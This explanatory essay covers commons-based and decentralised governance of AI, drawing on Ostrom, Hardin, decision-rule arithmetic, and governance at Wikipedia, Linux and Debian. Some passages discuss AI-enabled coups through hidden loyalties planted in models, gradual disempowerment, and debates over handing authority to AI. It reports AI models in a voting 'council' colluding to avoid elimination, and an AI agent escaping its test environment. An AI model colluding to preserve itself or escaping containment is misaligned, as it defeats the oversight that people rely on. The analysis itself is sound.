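# Commons-based and decentralised approaches to AI, and how they could keep people involved in decisions

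## What a commons is, what decentralised control is, and when people are really involved

Commons-based and decentralised approaches to artificial intelligence (AI) are ways of building and running AI systems so that no single company or government controls them. In some, a community owns a resource together and writes its own rules, as Wikipedia's volunteers do. In others, several independent parties share control, so that none can act alone. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) places commons-based governance of AI between two more familiar kinds: the market, where owners decide, and the state, where a regulator decides. The vocabulary of the commons is much older than AI and comes from the study of pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation canals.

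### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The best-known argument against shared resources comes from a biologist, Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He pictured a pasture "open to all". A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain that Hardin wrote as nearly +1. The extra grazing harms the pasture, but all the herdsmen share the harm, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. Since each herdsman gains more than he loses by adding an animal, they all do so.

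Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner 100 but costs the group 150 in lost grass, shared equally. An owner who adds a cow bears only 15 of that cost, so he gains 85. But if all ten add a cow, each earns 100 and loses 150, leaving him 50 worse off than if nobody had added one. Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* traces this reasoning to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted".

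Hardin saw two solutions, private property and coercion. He wanted the coercion to be "mutually agreed upon" by a majority of those affected, but his examples (taxes, parking fines, laws against robbing banks) are all imposed by governments. He did not consider that herdsmen might meet and write rules themselves.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel memorial prize in economics, spent much of her career showing that they often do. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, object that Hardin treated every jointly owned pasture as if it were under open access, where nobody has the right to keep anybody out. A commons, in Ostrom's sense, is a resource that a defined community shares and governs by rules it makes and enforces itself, including rules about who stays out. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, add that Hardin's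 herdsmen hardly talk to one another and think only of their immediate interest. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) describes laboratory versions of the pasture in which anonymous players who could not communicate overharvested, while players who could speak face to face did not.

None of this refutes Hardin where access is open, and several ocean fisheries collapsed much as he would have predicted. But mistaking a governed commons for open access has also done harm. Many developing countries nationalised forests and waters that villages had governed by custom. The village rules lost their legal standing, and the governments lacked the money and staff to keep people out. According to Hess and Ostrom's 2003 article, the result was open access in practice.

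### Eight principles of commons that last

Ostrom first looked for specific rules shared by long-lived commons, but found none because the rules varied too much from place to place. She did find more general regularities, which she published in 1990 as eight "design principles". Each translates fairly directly to a shared AI resource.

1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it. For AI that means naming the dataset, the model or the block of computer time that the group shares, and saying who belongs to the group.
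2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take out is in proportion to what they put in. A member who builds a product on a shared dataset and never contributes data, labour or money to it strains this principle.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. The users of a shared model would have a say in what it refuses to do. Garrido-Merchán thinks this principle separates a commons most sharply from a firm, where owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which works by statute.
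4. Whoever checks on the resource and its users is answerable to those users, or is one of them. Members of an AI commons would be able to inspect where the training data came from, how the model behaves and how much computing each member has used.
5. Penalties start small and grow. This one puzzled Ostrom, who knew from 15 years of research on policing that a penalty is supposed to outweigh the gain from the offence. In many commons the first fine is far too low for that. She came to see it as information: the offender learns that somebody noticed, and everybody else learns that the checks work. On a shared computing cluster, a member who overran would get a warning first, then a smaller allocation.
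6. Disputes get a quick, cheap, local hearing. A person who finds her medical notes in a shared dataset should not need a lawsuit to get them out.
7. Outside authorities let the group make its own rules. In the 1950s American fishing unions tried to limit entry to coastal fisheries, and the Department of Justice prosecuted them under antitrust law. For AI the issue is whether the law recognises a data trust, a cooperative or a licence as a valid way for a group to govern itself.
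8. Where the resource is part of something larger, small groups sit inside bigger ones. Speakers of each dialect might govern their own recordings, while a federation of the groups governs the speech model that all the recordings train.

The principles have held up fairly well in the kinds of settings they came from. Michael Cox coded 33 papers in which other scholars had tested them. By Ostrom's count, 24 were moderately or highly supportive, four were neutral and five were negative, one of them strongly. It is less clear how widely the principles apply. They concern why some arrangements last, and Ostrom used other variables, such as group size, leadership and dependence on the resource, to explain why a group organises at all. The 2007 book also describes the principles as findings about small, homogeneous systems and leaves open whether they apply to large ones. An AI model can have millions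 of users who never meet, so a missing principle there is a better reason to ask questions than to predict failure.

### Why information can be a commons

A pasture wears out and a theorem does not, which makes it odd at first to call information a commons. Economists sort goods by asking whether one person's use leaves less for others, and whether it is hard to keep people out. Fish in a lake answer yes to both, and economists call such things common-pool resources. Useful knowledge is hard to fence off, but using it leaves it whole. (In academic publishing "open access" simply means free to read, and for this reason it carries none of the danger of an open pasture.)

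The resources needed to share and maintain information do get used up. Hess and Ostrom's 2003 article distinguishes ideas from the facilities that store and carry them, such as shared computers and the internet, which become congested when too many people use them at once. Garrido-Merchán extends the point to AI. Copying a dataset doesn't deplete it, but people must still host it, document it, remove duplicates, track consent and defend its licence, and their time is limited. A benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, loses its value once its questions leak into models' training data.

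The legal scholar Yochai Benkler is more optimistic. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002), he argues that information poses only a problem of provision, meaning that somebody has to make it but nobody needs to ration it once it exists. That seems right for a finished file, if we count upkeep as continuing provision. But an AI system also needs computers to train and run on, and two groups cannot use the same chip at full capacity in the same hour. A shared AI system therefore needs people to provide and maintain its files, and it also needs rules for rationing its computers, like the rules irrigators write for sharing water.

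### When volunteers can make something together

Benkler asked how thousands of volunteers had written software as good as the Linux operating system without managers to assign the work or prices to attract people to it. He called this way of working peer production and argued that it thrives under three conditions.

The work must split into modules that people can make separately and at different times. Most modules should be small, but their sizes should vary so that a person with five minutes and a person with a free month can both be useful. Tens of thousands of volunteers mapped craters on Mars in five-minute sittings, but Benkler thought novels would be hard to divide this way. Integration, which means catching bad or malicious contributions and fitting the good ones together, must also take little effort or money. Under these conditions, motivation is no longer much of an obstacle.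 If 15,000 people share a job of several thousand hours, each has very little to do. The project can also have any number of free riders, because their use does not wear the product out.

Integration is also the step where control tends to return. Benkler allows that some projects reintroduce a little hierarchy for this step alone, and whoever decides which contributions count has power over all of them. If integration requires a lot of resources, he expects it either to fail or to end with the integrator keeping the value of the common work, which drives contributors away. He suspects that something similar happened at the internet company AOL, where volunteer discussion board moderators, who had no control over the service they had helped to build, left as they began to see that their work was raising the firm's value.

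Benkler also uses "commons" more loosely than Ostrom does. He would reserve the word for resources open to everyone in the world, with or without rules, so what he calls a commons can be what Ostrom calls open access.

### The parts of an AI system and who holds them

Control is decentralised when no single person or organisation can alone decide what a system does or change its rules. This depends on the decision rule, meaning how many of those sharing control must agree before something happens, and not just on how many share it. If five universities jointly run a model and any one of them can change it, control is not decentralised, and the least careful university determines how carefully the model is run. If three must agree, no university can act alone, and two can drop out without stopping the others. If all five must agree, each has a veto and the rules tend to stay as they are, good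 or bad. Ostrom observed in the field that groups without official recognition had to change their rules almost entirely by unanimity, because any member who lost a vote could call in the authorities. This made it harder to look for better rules.

An AI system also has several parts, and each can have a different holder.

| Part | What its holder decides | One way to spread it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the model learns from, and whose material stays out | Contributors form a cooperative and vote on licences |
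| Computing power | Who can train or run a model, and how large a one | Members pool machines, or a public body shares a supercomputer |
| Weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) | Who can run, copy or alter the model | The developer publishes them for download |
| Rules of behaviour | What the system should refuse, favour or disclose | The public or the users deliberate and vote |
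| Daily operation | Which version runs, who has access, when to switch it off | Several independent hosts run it |

Other writers divide the system differently. Garrido-Merchán adds the energy supply and the benchmarks that define what counts as progress, while Kostakis and Tympas (2025), in *AI as commons*, add expertise. Computing power is probably the hardest of these to hold in common, since access to it is easy to meter and deny, and only a few manufacturers supply it.

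Decentralising one part of an AI system can leave the rest centralised. A company can publish a model's weights, letting thousands of people run copies it cannot recall, and still be the only party with the data and machines to make the next version. Garrido-Merchán judges that open weights leave the concentration of power intact when the computing is closed and the data undisclosed. Something similar happened with free software. Kostakis and Tympas recount that volunteers built GNU/Linux hoping to level the playing field, and it now powers the largest technology companies.

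Their article also describes a small experiment by the YouTuber PewDiePie, who set up a "council" of AI models that answered questions and voted on the best answer. Models that kept losing were eliminated. The models began voting for one another to avoid elimination, at the expense of good answers, and stopped only when he replaced them with simpler ones. Kostakis and Tympas take this as a case for controlling one's own system, which is fair. It equally shows, though they do not dwell on this, that votes can be spread over many voters while one person sets the rules, controls the machines and can switch them off.

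People can hold a part without owning it outright. Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager split ownership into five rights: to enter, to take something out, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell. Someone who pays for a chatbot has roughly the first two, while someone who downloads a model can manage their own copy but has no say over the original. Schlager found that fishers with the first three rights could organise themselves, that the right to exclude helped further, and that the right to sell mattered less than economists had thought. This evidence suggests that a community could govern a dataset well without the right to sell it.

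### When involvement is meaningful

People can hold formal rights and still take no part in decisions. Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve has clear boundaries on official maps, yet in a survey that Ostrom cites, almost 80 per cent of the farmers in one community in its buffer zone knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. People can be left out in the same way wherever officials use AI. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) observe that AI already helps governments to allocate resources and increasingly informs court decisions.

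Involvement is meaningful when people know a decision is being made, have the time and skill to judge it, and can change both its outcome and the rules for making it. In an imaginary housing cooperative of 200 flats, the residents elect a board, which buys an AI system to rank repair requests. The board can cancel the contract, so the residents are formally in charge.

In March a tenant reports damp in her child's bedroom and gets a letter with a repair date in June. The letter does not mention that repairs are ranked, so she assumes a shortage of builders caused the delay and does not know there is a decision she could contest. The caretaker knows about the ranking, but he gets the list of 90 jobs at eight on Monday and the contractors start at nine. With forty seconds for each job, he can spot a wrong address but does not have time to judge whether damp should come before a broken lift.

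Suppose the board gives him a whole day and he spots the mistake. If the software has already sent out the orders and he can only attach a comment, the damp still won't be repaired until June. If he has a button that moves a job up the list, the bedroom is repaired in March. But the following week the software puts another damp bedroom at the bottom of the list, because the supplier set it to favour quick, cheap jobs and only the supplier can change that setting. The fourth condition is met once the members' meeting can change that priority and the supplier can't reverse the change in its next update without telling the members.

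The cooperative can do this without having 200 people study 90 jobs a week. Members could set the priorities once a year, let any tenant see and appeal her place in the queue, and pay the caretaker for the hours that checking takes, though the board probably bought the system to save those hours.

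## The case for decentralised control of AI, and the case against

A badly ranked repair list leaves one family living with damp for three months, but people who argue over decentralised control of AI usually have larger decisions in mind, such as who commands an army's AI systems or who may release a dangerous model. Much of their disagreement depends on the decision rule, meaning whose consent is needed before someone can act. Some fear a dictator who controls AI alone and needs nobody's consent, while others fear that if a hundred people hold a dangerous model, any one of them could recklessly release it without the others' agreement.

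### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the coup can fail. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check. Their premises are that AI systems will become able to do most of this work, and that whoever controls a system can make it obey one person, which is much harder to do with a soldier. If both are true, a small group with sole control of the best systems could take power with hardly any accomplices.

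They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him alone. An engineer could hide a secret loyalty in a model that an army later adopts. Or a few people inside one company could keep exclusive access to systems that plan and hack better than everybody else. Among other remedies, the authors want outside auditors to search for hidden loyalties and several independent parties to have access to the strongest capabilities.

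Sharing access to AI puts dangerous abilities in more hands, and ten factions armed with AI may be no safer than one. Someone worried about this could prefer a single project closely supervised by a legislature and the courts. But the supervisors would have to be able to refuse, so even that project needs a rule that stops any one person from putting its systems to a new use alone. The argument for decentralisation is therefore stronger as a case for requiring several people's consent than for giving everybody a copy.

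In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, accept part of the case for decentralised control, writing that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Having a handful of rival laboratories gives some protection, but it doesn't limit what each laboratory's leaders do with their own model.

### Local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument from knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Good decisions depend on what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". That knowledge is scattered among many people, goes out of date quickly and is often hard to write down, so the people who have it should decide, rather than a planner who waits for their reports. In his example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers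 use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine.

Hayek's remedy was the market, while Elinor Ostrom's was polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision are formally independent but take account of one another. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she recalled that her team's comparisons of American police departments never found a large central department that outdid smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods at jobs such as patrolling, though larger units suited services such as crime laboratories. Training a very large model looks more like running a crime laboratory, but deciding what it should tell patients in a village clinic looks more like patrolling, because the nurse there knows things that no developer does.

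A modern planner could reply that Hayek wrote before sensors and smartphones, and that AI can now collect and process information that no ministry could in 1945. Pournaras and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They argue that the world generates data faster than computers can process it, and that processing capacity has grown faster than transmission capacity, so much of the data would stay where it was produced. They add that no established science tells a planner which goal to optimise, and that planners who rely on data give too much weight to what they can measure and too little to things like trust and friendship.

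Engineers may solve the transmission problem, but the problem of goals is harder because people partly work out what they want by arguing about it. A system might correctly predict that the tenant with the damp bedroom would agree to wait until June if asked, but she still wouldn't have agreed to it.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without a coup and without any AI system plotting against them. The argument has four premises:

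1. Economies, states and cultures have served people's interests largely because they could not run without people.
2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship.
3. Decision-makers will face pressure to cut human involvement, and those who resist will lose their place to those who don't.
4. Losses in one area weaken people's defences in the others, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and opinion.

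The conclusion is that people could permanently lose influence over the systems they depend on. For example, a government that relies on income tax from ten million workers has to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If it relied instead on taxes from three AI companies, it would mostly have to keep those companies content.

This favours decentralised control because people whose labour nobody needs must get leverage elsewhere, such as from a share in the machines or a veto over their use. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting and consumer choice to weaken, so handing out shares and votes early would not be enough.

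*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios and points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. It is fair to question this, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, strike and sue for some time, and any of those could slow the technology down.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has made an empirical objection. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have predicted much more joblessness than there is if they had known what today's systems can do. He also conceded that he could be wrong, and that "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones. His evidence concerns the speed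 of the process more than its direction, and Kulveit and colleagues never claimed it would be fast.

### Defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme he calls d/acc in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). The "acc" is for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argues that people can govern themselves where technology or geography makes it easier to defend than to attack, as in the Swiss mountains. When attack is easier, they need a strong protector, who may then rule them. Since people can partly choose which technologies arrive first, he concludes that they should speed up those that protect people without putting anybody in charge. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that engineers can prove free of certain faults.

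It is often hard to say which technologies are defensive. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how AI systems found critical holes in the internet's core infrastructure in the autumn of 2026. Knowing about such a hole lets a defender patch it or an attacker break in. The defenders were helped by hearing first, which somebody had to arrange.

In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin conceded that defences might not be ready in time. As a fallback, he suggested building a chip into industrial AI hardware that would let it run only if three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every machine or none, so the bodies could not make exceptions. Withholding it could cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, and any one of the three could do so. This meets the definition of decentralised control, but control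 would be much less dispersed than in the world his first essay described.

### Community ownership

Kostakis and Tympas argue that the people who use AI and contribute to it should own and govern it. They reason that whoever controls data, computers and expertise, which they call the "means of prediction" after the economist Maximilian Kasy, sets the goals that AI systems pursue. They say companies set goals that make money, and that the results include unfair refusals of housing loans and news feeds that benefit from anger.

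Kostakis and Tympas say this would take models that outsiders can examine, public money, democratic control over how AI is used, and ownership by communities. The money should pay for maintaining tools as well as writing papers. Buying power could also help. Through the GovAI Coalition, hundreds of American public bodies already set shared standards for the AI they buy, and Kostakis and Tympas want workers and affected communities to join such groups as equals.

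The obvious objection to an AI commons is that large companies absorbed the last such commons, free software, as advocates themselves recount. Another objection concerns scale, and advocates answer that small, specialised models can match large ones at particular jobs. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), by the Decentralization Research Center, supports them up to a point. It draws on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, and concludes that alternatives exist everywhere except in chip manufacturing and the training of the very largest models. The centre favours decentralisation, which makes its admission about chips and training more credible. The lack of alternatives for the largest models is awkward for advocates, because fears about coups and disempowerment mostly concern those models, and a town can own the model that transcribes its council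 meetings without having any say over them.

### One reckless holder

The best-known argument against spreading control is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) set out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the details would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everybody knows.

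If several people can each take a step alone, and each judges its value with some error, the step will go ahead as soon as it looks worthwhile to one of them. A single person who overestimates its value by enough can therefore act for the whole group. This becomes more likely as the group grows, even if every member is careful and well-meaning.

Suppose 100 organisations hold a model that is too dangerous to release, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all 100 judge correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so if any one of them can release it alone, the chance of a release is about 63 per cent. That chance falls quickly if more of them must agree.

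| How many of the 100 must agree | Chance of a mistaken release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

If each holder has a 1 per cent chance of error, cutting the number of holders from 100 to 10, while still letting any one of them act, leaves a risk of about 10 per cent. Keeping all 100 but requiring five to agree reduces the risk much further. A single holder who makes 100 such decisions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake, the same as 100 holders who make one decision each.

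Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because a single mistaken objection can block a good release, such as one that lets hospitals fix a fault. If each of 100 holders has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, a good release will be blocked 63 per cent of the time. A rule of five in 100 almost never blocks a good release.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position talk to one another first, accept a vote, or ask themselves why nobody else has acted. All of this requires them to know who the others are. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the people who have them don't know who else does, and any one of them can misuse the model.

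### Many voters, one adviser

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a more encouraging result, now called the jury theorem. When voters choose between two options, a majority is more reliable than any one voter if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. Larger groups are more reliable still. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

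If all 101 instead follow the advice of the same AI system, and it is also right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, because everyone votes the same way. Even an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time would leave the group less accurate than if its members had voted independently. If just 20 of the 101 follow the 60 per cent adviser and the rest think for themselves, the majority is right only about 73 per cent of the time.

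Spreading control over many owners therefore achieves little if they all hand the decision to the same model, or to models that make the same mistakes. Voters can partly protect themselves by using different advisers, or by writing down their own view before seeing any advice. By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time, and a decent adviser would be a great improvement. An adviser that was right 99 per cent of the time would beat even the good voters, and anyone who objected to following it would need a reason other than accuracy.

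### Nobody in particular to blame

Large groups also dilute responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, and people who don't expect to be held responsible take less care. Among the 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, one person's vote decides the outcome about once in a hundred decisions. A voter who works this out has little reason to spend an evening reading the papers instead of asking a chatbot.

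Thompson was writing about government officials, which shows that a centralised body can have the problem too. He proposed holding each official responsible for what that person knew and did. The people running a shared AI system could apply this by recording who approved each change.

It could also use smaller groups. In a panel of 11, one vote is decisive about a fifth of the time. If each member is still right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. But if having a real say leads members to study the question until each is right 75 per cent of the time, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time, about as often as the majority of the 101 who didn't study.

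### The advantage of removing people first

Opponents of decentralisation can also argue that competition pushes people out of decisions, a premise that Kulveit and colleagues use too. Imagine ten insurers that each pay people to check the claims an AI system rejects. One dismisses its checkers and lowers its prices. The other nine may want to keep people involved, but they lose customers until they do the same. Like Hardin's herdsmen, each insurer gains by doing what leaves them all worse off. A single owner without rivals could afford to keep its checkers.

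It could also dismiss them without losing a customer, so a monopoly only removes the pressure and leaves the choice to its owner's goodwill. The alternative is a rule that binds all ten. OpenAI proposed one for AI laboratories on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. After an AI agent broke out of its test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily halted work on its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

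The proposal does not specify an initial limit, a penalty or who would check compliance. Ostrom found monitoring and penalties in most of the commons that lasted. A laboratory that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to comply.

### The dispute of November 2026

Five days earlier, leading AI companies had been arguing in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI, an idea already known as handoverism. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes it as the hope that humanity will survive by entrusting its future to a benevolent AI, and reports that many people she met in San Francisco thought this one of the better outcomes. She quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who imagines a godlike AI that people are satisfied is fully aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what is good for them. He writes that he would "rather let it choose its own direction for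 itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anybody could be sure that an AI was aligned, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

On 25 November, the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed sources, it reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. As Mills describes their reasoning, once AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

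Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that where lives and safety are at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. Rivals argued for keeping people in control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

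Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report.

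The two sides say nearly the same thing on the central question. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same phrase about handing governance to AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans. All three executives sell competing products, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before, so each had commercial reasons to sound like a defender of human control.

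Amodei's defence depends on a distinction between governing and completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Those examples are clearly tasks, but many decisions involve both. Ranking repairs, for example, is a task that also determines whose child sleeps in a damp room. Mills points to a 2024 essay in which Amodei described a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Amodei did not present this as a plan, but distributing a society's resources is a large part of governing it.

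Commentators outside the companies disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer such support from Amodei's writing, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches Amodei's public record and calls the Axios framing uncharitable. But in *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also argues that the companies have no workable alternative to handover, and that every other plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. He quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to AI because doing so has been the best predictor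 of success.

The executives also leave open which people should be in control. A world in which one chief executive commanded every system would still count as "human control", and Davidson and his co-authors fear that outcome. Amodei's democratic processes and OpenAI's statement that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence both go further, but neither includes a voting body or a decision rule. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, proposes that billions of AI systems work for eight billion people, instead of one or two systems running everything. How much control this decentralised approach would give people depends partly on how many companies make the underlying models and whether users can change the rules those models follow.

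## How volunteers build and govern shared resources

Wikipedia's volunteers can change most of the rules they work under, which users of a commercial AI system usually can't do. Wikipedia began in 2001, and the free-software projects Linux and Debian are almost a decade older, so researchers have had time to see who uses the power to change rules and who ends up holding it.

### One edit on Wikipedia

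Suppose a retired engineer changes the height of a dam in an English Wikipedia article from 88 metres to 91, citing a leaflet from the visitor centre. On most articles the new figure appears at once, before anyone reviews it. Other volunteers watch recent changes, using software that helps them spot vandalism. Any of them can keep the edit, improve it, or revert the article to its earlier text.

An engineer might change a height given in a Wikipedia article, only for another editor to revert it because a government register gives 88. The engineer can restore her figure, but a rule from 2004 bars either of them from reverting more than three times in a day. They are supposed to discuss the disagreement on the article's talk page, using sources and written policies, until they reach a consensus. They may find that one source measures from the riverbed and the other from the foundations, and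 include both figures in the article.

If two Wikipedia editors can't agree, either can open a request for comment, which invites other editors into the discussion, normally for 30 days. An uninvolved editor then reads the arguments and summarises what the group decided, which may differ from a count of votes. MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* describes an analysis of about 7,000 requests from 2011 to 2017. Editors formally closed 57 per cent of them, and roughly another tenth ended because nearly everyone agreed. The remaining third lapsed without a decision. The researchers, who also interviewed ten of the most frequent closers, blamed badly worded questions, long quarrels and subjects too obscure to interest other editors. They also found that too few people were willing to close the hard cases.

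If the two editors start fighting, an administrator can lock the article or block their accounts. English Wikipedia has about 800 administrators, all volunteers, and other editors choose them, basically by public vote. Candidates with more than 75 per cent support normally pass and those below 65 per cent fail. A smaller group of trusted editors decides the cases in between. The Arbitration Committee, a group of 15 editors, ranks above the administrators, and its rulings are binding. In January 2025 it barred eight editors from articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict because of their conduct.

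The committee judges how people behave and generally doesn't rule on what articles say. Administrators have no special authority over content either, so nobody on Wikipedia can make the final decision about what height an article gives for the dam.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the servers and employs the staff, can act without following these steps. In 2019 it banned an English Wikipedia editor on its own authority, and 21 administrators resigned. In May 2026 it disbanded a team of engineers who built tools for editors. More than 800 editors pledged to stop editing if the staff's union called a strike. The foundation depends on volunteers to write the encyclopedia, even though they can't outvote it on such matters.

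### One change to Linux, and a vote in Debian

Linux is a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware. A programmer who fixes a fault in, say, the code for a network card emails the change to the maintainer responsible for that code and to a public mailing list. Reviewers criticise it, the programmer revises it, and the maintainer accepts or rejects it. Accepted changes eventually reach Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991 and normally merges them into the official version.

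The Linux kernel project's continuity plan, adopted in January 2026, counts more than 100 maintainers but acknowledges that the final step, adding changes to the official version, is centralised. According to TechSpot, Linus Torvalds still has the final say on every contribution. Others have done the job when necessary, as in 2018 for version 4.19. If nobody in charge of the official version could continue, an organiser would have 72 hours to open a discussion with the people invited to the latest maintainers' summit. Within two weeks, that group would announce what happens next. The plan gives no voting rule, and contributors outside the group would have no formal part in the choice.

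Debian, a complete operating system usually built around the Linux kernel, is developed by a project whose members vote. Debian's constitution (2022) leaves each decision first to the developer doing the work, then sets out who can overrule whom.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| How to maintain one program | The developer responsible for it | The Technical Committee (up to eight developers), by 3 to 1 |
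| Technical policy | The Technical Committee | A vote of all developers, by 2 to 1 |
| General business, such as appointments | The project leader, whom developers elect each year, or the leader's delegates | A vote of all developers, by a simple majority |
| The constitution itself | A vote of all developers, by 3 to 1 | Another such vote |

The leader can appoint delegates but can't reverse their decisions. Delegates also decide who may join or must leave, which the leader may not do directly. According to the constitution, this rule is meant to keep power over membership from concentrating in the leader's hands.

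A few Debian developers can challenge a decision. If the project had 1,000 developers, one of them could force a vote with the support of five others. With ten supporters, the proposal could also put the disputed decision on hold immediately, and a quick vote would then settle whether it stayed on hold. An option can win only if enough voters prefer it to "none of the above". This quorum is one and a half times the square root of the number of developers, which comes to 48 people for 1,000 developers and 95 for 4,000, so it grows much more slowly than the project.

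Voters rank the options, and the count compares each pair. Suppose 100 developers are deciding how to spend a donation:

- 40 prefer servers, then a conference, then translation.
- 35 prefer translation, then a conference, then servers.
- 25 prefer a conference, then servers, then translation.

The conference has the fewest first choices, but it beats servers by 60 to 40 and translation by 65 to 35, so it wins. Sometimes the results form a circle, with servers beating the conference, the conference beating translation and translation beating servers. The count then excludes the weakest of the three victories. Voss's *The Debian Voting System* describes this system as a modified form of Condorcet's method.

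These votes can stop people from doing something more easily than they can make anyone do it. Under the constitution, nobody has to do work they don't want to, though they mustn't obstruct a valid decision. A majority can tell a developer to support an old type of computer, but the computer will go unsupported if nobody volunteers to write the code.

Torvalds can refuse a change without holding a vote, and one person's judgement can keep standards consistent. But contributors who think he has become careless can't vote to remove him. By the definition used so far, control of Debian is decentralised but control of the official Linux kernel isn't, no matter how many people write it.

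### How these projects compare with Ostrom's commons

Monitoring is easier in these projects than in a fishery. Wikipedia keeps a public history of almost every edit, and kernel developers review changes on open mailing lists. Debian publishes enough about each vote for anyone to check the count, without revealing who cast which ballot. Wikipedia's penalties rise in steps, from a warning to a short block to a ban. All three projects put small groups inside larger ones. Each language edition of Wikipedia makes many of its own rules, and maintainers look after separate parts of Linux or Debian.

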